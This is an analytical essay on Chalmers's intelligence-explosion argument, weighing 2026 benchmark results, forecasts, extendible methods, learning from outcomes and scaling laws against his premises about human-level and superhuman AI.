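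Much of this disagreement concerns thresholds that Chalmers didn't use. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An average person doesn't outperform humans at most work, so a system could fail this definition and still be AI in Chalmers's sense.

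The test results are more useful than the declarations. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, which remove that memory so that models from different companies can be compared. The higher score seems fairer for Chalmers's purposes, since an average person taking the test also remembers the last move. But according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, warned that its environments are closed and deterministic and that solving them does not prove AGI.

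Astra did much worse on office work. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores look weak, but it's hard to say what they mean for Chalmers's definition without knowing how an average person would do on the same tests.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Most people can't program at all, so these models are well past the average human at software. However,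 METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a system that fails half the time may be of little use to an employer. Success on separate software tasks is also weak evidence that a model can do work that depends on knowing colleagues, customers or the history of a project.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of human-level AI also vary with the definition. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI under a much stricter definition, a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median estimate of 80 per cent for the chance that most of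 the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expects it in 2047.

Even the slower forecasts therefore fall well inside Chalmers's limit of centuries, and they concern a standard far above his. The experts' 80 per cent is also higher than his 2010 estimate of somewhat over one-half for human-level AI by 2100. His remark that he would be surprised to see it before about 2040 looks much less safe than it did. However, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) concludes that the main disagreements between optimists and sceptics about timelines persist because no clear evidence has settled them.

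### If AI matches people only on some tasks

Chalmers's definition compares a system's overall intelligence with an average person's, but it doesn't say how to combine very uneven abilities. A system that writes better code than almost anyone but loses track of an ordinary office procedure has no obvious place on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the assumption that intelligences can be put in a single order with humans as the benchmark.

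Whether AI already exists depends on how the definition applies to uneven systems. It probably does on a loose reading, where strength in many areas compensates for weakness in others, but not on a strict reading, where a system has to match the average person in every area. The strict reading doesn't refute the equivalence premise, because nearly all of the centuries Chalmers allowed are still to come. On that reading the premise is still a prediction, but a much more plausible one than in 2010.

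The choice of reading matters because the extension premise says that AI+ will follow AI within decades. If AI arrived by 2026 and AI+ still hasn't appeared by late in the century, that would count heavily against the premise. If AI hasn't arrived, those decades haven't begun. A defender can't use the loose reading to claim that the equivalence premise has come true and then switch to the strict one if AI+ is late.

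An explosion may also not require AI in either sense. Chalmers noted in 2010 that it could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, as long as that system could improve itself or design better successors. He thought it wasn't obvious that such systems would exist, since humans were the clearest example of a system able to start the process. Systems with uneven abilities make the possibility more realistic, because a machine could become very good at AI research while remaining worse than an average person at many other things. A machine could also match the average person at almost everything and still be too weak at research to design its own successor. The equivalence premise would then be true, but no explosion would follow from that system's own efforts.

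## The second premise: extendible methods

According to the extension premise, if people build a machine as intelligent as an average person, machines more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, absent defeaters. Chalmers's first reason for believing this was that, throughout the history of computing, every new product has soon become obsolete because somebody made a better one. He expected the same to happen to human-level AI.

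He put the argument like this:

1. If there is AI, its makers will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, we will have the capacity to extend the method, soon after.
3. Extending the method that produces an AI will yield an AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Given this definition, Chalmers thought, the second and third steps follow immediately. If a method is easy to improve, we will soon be able to improve it, and when we do, we will get something more intelligent than we had. That leaves the first step as the only one that needs evidence. (A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, has him treating the first two steps as true by definition, which would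 hide the one that matters.)

### Which methods are extendible

Some ways of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible. Chalmers's first example is biological reproduction, which works reliably, but better sex would not give us more intelligent babies. Genetic engineering may change this one day.

Brain emulation has a similar problem, since making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original brain. Of the routes to AI, emulation most clearly stops at the human level, which is awkward for Chalmers because he found it the easiest to defend and made it his main argument for the equivalence premise.

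He thought that the other routes were likely to be extendible:

- **Direct programming.** Programmers can improve almost every program that anyone has written, so they could probably improve an AI too.
- **Machine learning.** Researchers could improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process.
- **Artificial evolution.** They could likewise improve the evolutionary algorithm and let it run for longer.

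These generalizations from past software are weaker than they look. Programmers often make a program faster or more reliable without making it better at its task in any sense that resembles intelligence. Some programs also can't be improved at their task, such as one that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

An opponent could claim that human-level AI would be at a ceiling of this kind, and Chalmers described two versions of the claim. Humans might already be as intelligent as a system can be, or at least at a local peak from which no easy path leads upwards. Alternatively, more intelligent systems might be possible, but our ability to create them might stop at exactly the human level. He thought both versions were worth recording but neither was very plausible. Each requires a coincidence, since nothing about computation or engineering singles out the human level of intelligence.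 The coincidence would be smaller for a system that learns mainly by imitating people, so a ceiling at the human level is a serious worry for today's language models.

### If emulation comes first

If the first AI is an emulated brain, the method that produced it may not be extendible. Chalmers argued that such a method can still help people find one that is. Emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, and might create AI+ much sooner than we could without them. Engineers could modify the emulations to make them more intelligent. Studying them might also teach us a lot about how thinking works in general.

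Strictly speaking, this changes the argument, because the first step is false as worded if the first AI is an emulation. Chalmers then needs the weaker claim that if there is AI, there will soon after be AI produced by an extendible method. AI+ still follows, but with an extra delay.

Chalmers added that if AI is possible, people should be able to produce it through learning or evolution. This supports the fallback, because it means there is an extendible method for the emulated researchers to find. It doesn't show that people will use learning or evolution to produce the first AI.

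The length of the delay depends largely on the cost of computing. In ten years, a thousand emulated researchers running at ten times human speed would do work that would take a thousand people a century. But engineers will probably create the first emulation when computers are only just powerful enough to run one, so early emulations may be few, expensive and slower than the people they copy. The fallback works within decades only if computing keeps getting cheaper.

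Modifying the emulations might be quicker. Engineers could try thousands of small changes on copies of the same brain and keep the few that help, without needing to know why they help. Most changes to a working brain would presumably do harm, but engineers could discard a damaged copy and go back to the original. With enough computing power, this would be a form of artificial evolution starting at human level.

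### Enhanced brains

People might also reach AI+ by enhancing brains, without building AI first. Chalmers mentioned genes, drugs, surgery and education as possible means. Surgeons could implant computing devices that replace or extend parts of the brain. People could also surround the brain with ever more sophisticated tools until the tools become part of an "extended mind", an idea he and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed in 1998.

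Chalmers's stipulations about the human baseline and nonbiological parts allow enhanced people to count as AI+. Because the baseline is current human standards, a person can exceed the human level and still be human. He used DNA as a rough test of what is biological, so people who enhance their brains by wholly biological means need not count as artificial.

Oddly, someone who outthinks everyone alive today with a memory implant would count as AI+, but someone who does so because of edited genes would not clearly qualify. This makes little difference to the argument, because either person could design more intelligent systems.

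The extended mind thesis causes more trouble. If a laptop can be part of a scientist's mind, then the best scientists with laptops may already be more intelligent than any unaided human, in which case AI+ arrived some time ago. To avoid this conclusion, the baseline has to include the tools people use now. "Current human standards" can be read that way, though Chalmers did not say so explicitly.

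Enhancement has a clear advantage over building AI because it can start with a very gifted person. Even a modest improvement might then produce someone more intelligent than any human today, who might find further enhancements that nobody else could, and so on. But Chalmers expected this process to slow down, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what can be added to it. He suspected that enhancement would be at best the first stage of an explosion, and that people would sooner or later either drop the biological core or design entirely new systems.

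### Crossing the human range

In the symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers agreed in his reply that a single method would probably not lead all the way from AI to superintelligence, but said his argument had never required one. He uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, and for that "small finite extendibility is enough". After that, he relies on more intelligent designers, who would keep finding new methods. McDermott accepted that AI+ was possible, so his objection was mainly to the step after it.

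Chalmers is right that the method doesn't have to be extendible without limit, but a small extension may not be enough. If the first AI only just matches an average person, its makers have to extend their method across the whole upper half of the range of human intelligence to reach AI+.

This gap is easy to overlook. Prinz (2013), for example, summarizes the extension premise as a claim about intelligence beyond that of "ordinary human brains". A small improvement on an average mind would meet that description, but the resulting above-average AI would not be AI+ by Chalmers's definitions.

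The gap also undermines the claim that the third step is true by definition. Improving an extendible method yields a system more intelligent than the last one, but not necessarily more intelligent than every human. Chalmers could define a method as extendible only if people can easily improve it enough to surpass the best human. The third step would then be true by definition, but the first would become a much stronger claim, and "Programmers can improve almost every program" doesn't establish it.

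If IQ scores followed a normal curve even at the extremes, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the highest score among eight billion people should be about 195, or 95 points above average. Chalmers used a similar figure in his reply to Hanson, where he treated a gain of 90 points as roughly the level of AI+. But IQ ranks people against each other, so it doesn't measure how much harder it is to build a mind that scores 195 than one that scores 100.

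Chalmers seems to think that the range of human intelligence is narrow, since he described the difference between Alan Turing and an average human as "relatively small" when discussing design ability. Biology gives this some support, because the two have brains of the same basic design, and whatever separates them evolved very recently compared with what separates humans from mice. But Chalmers's point was that this small difference leads Turing to design a computer and the average human to design nothing of importance. If we judge intelligence by what a system produces, as he stipulated, his example suggests a wide range.

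Chess gives a rough idea of how long the crossing can take. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, became the first to beat a person in tournament play. It was already better than the average person, who barely plays. Even with steady improvement and plenty of ideas, programmers took another thirty years to build one that could beat the world champion, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess is only one skill, though, and a field with far more money and researchers might move much faster.

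Thirty years still falls within Chalmers's "decades", so his time limit fits the gap better than his phrase about small extendibility does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of improvement takes two years and adds five points on the IQ scale. Then going from 100 to 195 takes 19 rounds, or 38 years. The extension premise would be true, but only because researchers could keep improving the method. If the gains shrank from round to round, researchers might never reach 195. This is a version of McDermott's complaint that the later increases could converge, applied to the human range.

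Chalmers could not count on the first AI to do this work either. Very few people of average ability could contribute to AI research, so a machine of average ability might not contribute much. The "we" in the second step would then be mostly human researchers, and Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines would not apply until those researchers had made most of the needed improvements. This problem would disappear if the first AI were already far above average at research. It would also shrink if the first AI were an emulation, because its makers could choose to copy a brilliant scientist, but they would then have to find a way to extend emulation, which is not extendible as it stands.

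### Extendible methods and P versus NP

McDermott (2012) also raised a mathematical objection, claiming in an informally stated theorem that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

P and NP are classes of problems. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true, but most computer scientists believe it isn't, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

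Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrate the difference. The first problem is to decide whether two numbers have a common factor greater than 1. Euclid's algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the smaller number, which is very fast. The second, satisfiability, is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing which of its variables are true and which are false. Checking any one choice is easy, but a formula with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup> possible choices, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Cleverer methods are much faster on many formulas, but no known method is fast on every formula.

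Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute explained that McDermott used this idea to define an extendible method. Each round of improvement yields a program that can solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size grows from round to round. If the rounds are quick, such a method would lead to P = NP, because we could solve a problem of any size by running enough rounds to get a program that handles that size and then using the program.

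In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon accepted that P probably does not equal NP but denied that this counts against Chalmers. An intelligence explosion, as they and Chalmers understand it, requires programs that vastly outperform humans, not programs that quickly solve every problem in an NP-complete class, which humans can't do either. Muehlhauser later reported that he had sent McDermott this rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it.

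Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can decide who wins from every chess position on boards of any size. This holds whether or not P = NP. Programmers still extended their methods until no human could beat their programs. This was possible because a program only has to choose better moves than its opponent.

The result in the title therefore seems to concern a much more demanding kind of extendibility than Chalmers had in mind. The journal's version of McDermott's paper is also a poor guide to his views, because a miscommunication led the editors to publish a faulty draft. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend reading the corrected version, which McDermott posted on his web page at Yale.

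A reader pointed out to Muehlhauser that McDermott had also argued that Chalmers failed to show that existing methods are extendible *enough*. Muehlhauser conceded that the P versus NP rebuttal didn't address this complaint, but thought Chalmers's reply adequate. That reply rests on the remark about small finite extendibility, so it is adequate only if the human range is narrow or the improvements keep coming.

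If P does not equal NP, some tasks will stay out of reach for any machine. This would limit what a superintelligence could do, but it would not place a barrier near the human level. In a LessWrong discussion of *Many common problems are NP hard and why that matters for AI*, one participant called complexity a "soft limit" in some circumstances, because people can often get around it by using better hardware, writing more efficient programs or solving a slightly different problem. Airlines, for instance, schedule their crews without finding the best possible schedule. A machine that found better schedules than any human planner would have passed the human level at that task, even if it never found the best one.

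## Can learned and opaque systems be extended beyond the human level?

Chalmers counted machine learning, the route to AI that has gone furthest, among the methods likely to be extendible. But it produces systems that nobody fully understands. A large language model contains billions of numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Engineers can read or change any of these numbers but cannot tell from them why the model gives a particular answer. Philosophers call such a system epistemically opaque. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes such systems as closed to analysis even though people have causal access to their parts.

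Opacity need not defeat the extension premise, because extendibility is a property of the method, and people can improve a method without understanding what it produces. A team that wants a better model can change the training text, the number of connections in the network, or the rule that adjusts those connections after each error. It tries each change on small networks, keeps the changes that help, and then trains a large network with all of them. No one needs to know what a particular connection does. Farmers similarly turned a wild grass into maize without knowing that genes exist.

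Improving a system by trial requires a way to tell whether the new version is better than the old one. Engineers who don't understand intelligence well enough to predict whether a change will help have to measure its effect. Whether people can extend an opaque system past the human level therefore depends largely on whether anyone can measure success past that level, which is much easier for some kinds of task than for others.

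### Aleksander on self-knowledge

According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, one of the sceptics in the symposium, thought that people could not build superhuman systems without complete self-knowledge and a full theory of how people think. He also claimed that, judging by existing AI, human-level AI was far off. Awret reports that Aleksander did not expect people in the foreseeable future to design machines that are as good as we are at designing machines.

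Chalmers replied that the state of AI in 2012 might cast doubt on human-level AI within years or even decades, but not within centuries. He gave two answers to the objection about self-knowledge. Engineers could emulate a brain by brute force without much theoretical understanding, then gain that understanding by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also take a route different from that of human intelligence, in which case knowledge of human thinking would not be needed.

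The answer about emulation only partly addresses Aleksander's claim, which was about systems more intelligent than humans. A faithful copy of a brain would not be such a system.

The answer based on evolution and learning is much better. Evolution has no knowledge of anything, yet it produced humans from small-brained animals, so self-knowledge cannot be a general requirement for producing something more intelligent than what came before. Aleksander would have to explain why it becomes a requirement at exactly the human level. His claim is more plausible if designing a system means choosing every part for a reason, as an architect does. But engineers who train a network choose the training process, which then sets the network's parts.

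A weaker version of his claim still holds. Without a theory of intelligence, people may not know what to measure. Winning at chess is easy to define, but better judgement than that of the wisest person alive is much harder to define.

### The ceiling from human work

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, nearly all of it written by people. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's connections to make the correct word more likely. A perfect predictor of human writing would write like a human, which suggests that this training cannot take a model beyond the human level.

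*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued for such a ceiling in detail. David Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They wrote that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics. In mathematics, coding and science, most of the text good enough to improve a strong system has already been used or soon will be, and existing text does not contain theorems or scientific breakthroughs that no one has discovered yet.

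They illustrated this with the history of physics. A system trained on thoughts and expert answers from a thousand years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on those from three hundred years ago in Newtonian terms. More text from the same period would not have helped either system reach the next theory. People reached it by making hypotheses and running experiments.

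Silver and Sutton also saw a ceiling in the training that follows the prediction stage, when human raters compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so if a better strategy looks wrong to them, they mark it down and the model learns to avoid it.

These ceilings are less rigid than they sound. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. His example was a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is far harder when the numbers are large. No current model can do this for very large numbers, but the example shows that perfect prediction would require abilities beyond the writers' own. A model also learns from millions of people,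 so it can combine knowledge from more fields than any one person has mastered.

Human raters can likewise recognize answers they couldn't have produced. Someone who would never have found a proof may still follow it, just as checking a solution to a satisfiability problem is easier than finding one. Human judgement therefore limits a system to what people can recognize as good, which is some way above what they can do themselves. This limit matters most for work whose quality even experts can't judge in advance, such as a research programme that looks misguided to everyone in the field.

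### Learning from outcomes

A system can avoid both ceilings if it learns from what happens instead of from human examples or opinions. Board games gave the clearest early demonstration. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with nothing but the rules:

1. The network starts with random connections, so its first moves are almost random.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it looks ahead through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would have picked unaided.
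3. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that it prefers the moves found by looking ahead and predicts the winner more accurately.
4. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and the games got better as it improved. It soon beat the best existing programs, which in chess and Go were already stronger than any human.

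An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, allowed a direct test of whether learning from human games limits how well a program can play Go. Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that they had also trained a network on the games of strong human players. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training.

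Mathematics allows a similar method because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, where every step follows explicit rules. Silver and Sutton describe DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

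Nobody had to understand how these networks worked internally to improve them. Human players later studied AlphaZero's games and changed how they play chess and Go, so in this case people's understanding came after the improvement.

In games and formal proofs, unlike most human work, success is exactly defined, a computer can check it at once, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They proposed that future systems learn from measurable effects in the world. A language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a health assistant from its users' heart rate, sleep and activity. To let people choose the goal, they suggested a second network that selects and combines these signals according to what the user asks for.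 Developers would adjust this network when the user is dissatisfied.

Their chapter advocates methods on which they had built their careers, but it doesn't test the proposal. The proposal is also harder to carry out when outcomes are slower. Exam results arrive within months, but another of their examples is an AI scientist that learns from carbon dioxide levels, which take years to respond to a policy, and there is only one atmosphere to test policies on. Measurements also reflect what people want only imperfectly, so a tutor that learns from exam results may teach students how to pass exams rather than understand the subject.

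Learning from outcomes therefore removes the human ceiling most convincingly for games, formal mathematics, and programs that a computer can test. It could do the same, more slowly, for branches of science where experiments are quick and cheap. It offers much less for tasks where people disagree about what counts as success or can't measure it soon enough to be useful.

### Redesign without reading the network

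If engineers can't understand how a network works, the network presumably can't either. I. J. Good imagined people teaching a machine how its own parts fit together so that it could design a better machine. A system that doesn't understand how it works seems poorly suited to doing this.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a self-improving program, the "Gödel machine", that relies on complete access to its own workings. It rewrites part of its code once it has proved mathematically that the change will be useful. In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up*, his contribution to the symposium, Schmidhuber claimed that progress towards self-improving AI was already well beyond what many philosophers and futurists realized. Chalmers was cautious, because implementations of Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. The proof requirement is particularly hard to meet for neural networks,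 since nobody knows how to prove in advance that a change to billions of connections will make a system better at writing or medicine.

More recent work replaces proof with testing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several such experiments. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running programs:

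- **Darwin Gödel Machine.** Coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps new versions on the basis of their scores on programming tests. The changes affect the software around a language model and leave the model itself alone.
- **Autoresearch.** An agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small network, and an automatic measure of the training result scores each trial.
- **NanoGPT Speedrun.** Agents run a large automated search for faster ways to train a small language model. The company Prime Intellect reported that they beat its human baseline.
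- **Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher.** Agents working in parallel look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They outperformed people in a limited comparison.

None of these methods requires reading a network's connections. The agents work on the training code and surrounding software, which people and machines can both read. *DeepMind Built an AI That Invents* reports that Silver said in an interview that DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, which outperformed all the human-made ones. The claim is sweeping and reported secondhand, but it describes the same approach, in which a system improves the learning method and training determines the network's contents.

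So a system doesn't have to understand itself to help build a better successor, and Good's argument requires only a successor. But because these systems are opaque, the agents may not know why a change helps, so they can't be sure that it will also help a much larger network. They have to test it, and a full test of a large model takes an expensive training run. The successes listed above all involved a score that a computer could calculate, and most used small models. Faster training can also make a model cheaper without making it more intelligent.

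### The price of scale

Developers can often improve a network just by making it larger and training it for longer on more text. But if each further increase improves the network less, progress by this route could stall near the human level.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured these returns in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's prediction error *L* falls smoothly as the computation *C* used in training grows, roughly according to the formula

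*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times as much computation cuts the error by only about 11 per cent, because it multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89. Halving the error would take about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much computation.

These returns diminish steeply, but they don't imply a ceiling near the human level. Nothing in the formula corresponds to that level, and prediction error isn't the same as ability. A small drop in error may bring a large gain in what a model can do, and researchers can find out only by testing it. The formula also applies only to scaling up one training method, so it can't be used to predict the effect of finding a better one.

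The amount of computation needed matters for the time limit in the extension premise. If people could reach AI+ only by increasing computation a millionfold, it might well not arrive within decades of AI. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing" and concluded that developers should switch to learning from experience. That switch eases the shortage of data for tasks such as formal proof, where a system can produce its own training examples, but the system still needs the computation. For tasks that a system can learn only from human examples, both the shortage of data and the need for computation remain.

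### Mathematics at and beyond the human record

If systems trained on human work could not exceed the human level, that limit should be visible in mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether an answer is right.

FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of maths problems whose final answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in many of the FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it in September 2026. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has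 fallen!*.

The problems' writers already knew the answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system had gone beyond what mathematicians collectively know. But the problems come from different specialities, and probably no single mathematician could solve all of them. On research-level questions with definite answers, Astra seems to have a wider range than any individual human. This is evidence against the idea that learning from people limits a system to the level of one very good person.

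Open problems are a harder test because there is no known answer to imitate. Epoch also tested Astra on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Solving two of the 68 open problems shows that a learned system can in places go beyond what humans have done. It doesn't show how far, because some open problems have resisted serious attempts for decades while others may have attracted little attention. The result also lacks a human comparison. A good mathematician with the same budget might have solved none, and a team of specialists with several years might have solved more than two.

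Formal proof provides better evidence of correctness. Many mathematicians now use Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

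People can rely on a proof from a model nobody understands if a simple, transparent program has checked it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and decide whether the theorem is worth having. OpenAI chose which manuscripts to release, so the number of papers is weak evidence of how often the model fails.

### AI research without an automatic check

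Much of science has no automatic checker like Lean, and this is partly true of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on AI research with a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

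The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain kind of model expects. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite.

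Both papers failed. The authors gave the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, where 6 is a strong acceptance.

The failures had little to do with technical skill. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also similar to the human authors' ideas.

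The agents went wrong in judging what the evidence showed and deciding what to do next. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and then wrote up negative results as if they were substantial findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unused. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the paper on detecting changed data, objected that the agent had concluded no useful signal existed after a few signals failed.

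The agents also had access to AI reviewers. Over many rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that judging research may currently be easier for AI than producing it. If an automatic judge were reliable, research would have a checkable outcome, and developers could train systems on it. But the researchers had two bad papers and no good one, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewing system would have rejected any paper it was given.

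The experiment was small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, but the scores were so low that this is unlikely to have changed the verdict. A repeat on one of the two questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software produced similar failures. The researchers have not yet tested the strongest models of late 2026 and plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

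Getting a paper accepted at a leading AI conference is also a demanding test, which almost no one of average ability could pass. The rejections are therefore not evidence against the existence of AI in Chalmers's sense, but they do count against any claim that these systems match the best human researchers.

### Better than the best human at some things

AI+ has to be more intelligent than the best human overall, not just better at one task or even many. A chess program that beats the world champion is useless for anything else. Overall intelligence, on any reasonable reading, includes judgement about which questions to pursue and when to abandon an approach. In late 2026, AI systems surpass the best humans at board games, and probably in the range of research-level mathematics problems they can answer, but they have not shown this kind of judgement.

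The extension premise depends on whether improvement on checkable tasks will spread to tasks that are harder to check. It might spread directly if reasoning skills learned from mathematics and programming carry over to less well-defined problems. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had excellent engineering skills but poor research judgement, which suggests that the transfer is at best incomplete. Alternatively, developers might build automatic judges good enough to train systems on open-ended work. A judge trained only on human opinions would bring back the ceiling set by human raters, so it would probably have to learn from how research turns out, which can take years to become clear.

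A system could outdo the best human AI researchers without being AI+ if building better AI consists mostly of raising scores that a computer can calculate. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is of this kind and how much depends on open-ended research.

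## The third premise: the induction from AI+ to AI++

According to the amplification premise, absent defeaters, superintelligence will follow within decades of the first machine more intelligent than any human. Chalmers supports this premise by restating Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction over a series of machines. An induction shows that something holds for the first member of a series and that whenever it holds for one member, it also holds for the next.

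### The chain of machines

Chalmers sets up the series with four stipulations:

- **AI<sub>1</sub>** is the first AI+.
- **AI<sub>0</sub>** is the creator of AI<sub>1</sub>, whether human or artificial.
- **δ** (delta) is the difference in intelligence between AI<sub>1</sub> and AI<sub>0</sub>. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ.
- **AI<sub>n+1</sub>** is an AI that AI<sub>n</sub> created and that is significantly more intelligent than AI<sub>n</sub>.

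The argument then runs:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI<sub>1</sub>.
2. For every *n* above 0, if there is an AI<sub>n</sub>, then absent defeaters there will be an AI<sub>n+1</sub>.
3. If there is an AI<sub>n</sub> for every *n*, there will be AI++.
4. So, if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Chalmers treats the first premise as true by definition. The third requires only that enough steps of size δ eventually add up to superintelligence. The argument depends mainly on the second, which he derives from two definitions and one substantive claim. By definition, each AI<sub>n</sub> is more intelligent than the system that created it, and absent defeaters a system uses its capacity to create intelligent systems. The substantive claim is that if AI<sub>n</sub> is significantly more intelligent than AI<sub>n−1</sub>, it can create a system significantly more intelligent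 than any that AI<sub>n−1</sub> can create. This assumes the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

The step from AI<sub>1</sub> to AI<sub>2</sub> shows how these parts fit together:

1. AI<sub>1</sub> is more intelligent than AI<sub>0</sub> by δ.
2. By the substantive claim, AI<sub>1</sub> can therefore create a system that beats everything AI<sub>0</sub> can create by at least δ.
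3. AI<sub>0</sub> can create AI<sub>1</sub>, because it did.
4. So AI<sub>1</sub> can create a system that beats AI<sub>1</sub> itself by at least δ.
5. Absent defeaters, AI<sub>1</sub> will create it, and the result is AI<sub>2</sub>.

AI<sub>2</sub> is at least as far above AI<sub>1</sub> as AI<sub>1</sub> was above AI<sub>0</sub>, so the same reasoning produces AI<sub>3</sub>, and so on without end. Anyone who accepts the definitions can reject the conclusion only by disputing the substantive claim or the step that adds up the gains.

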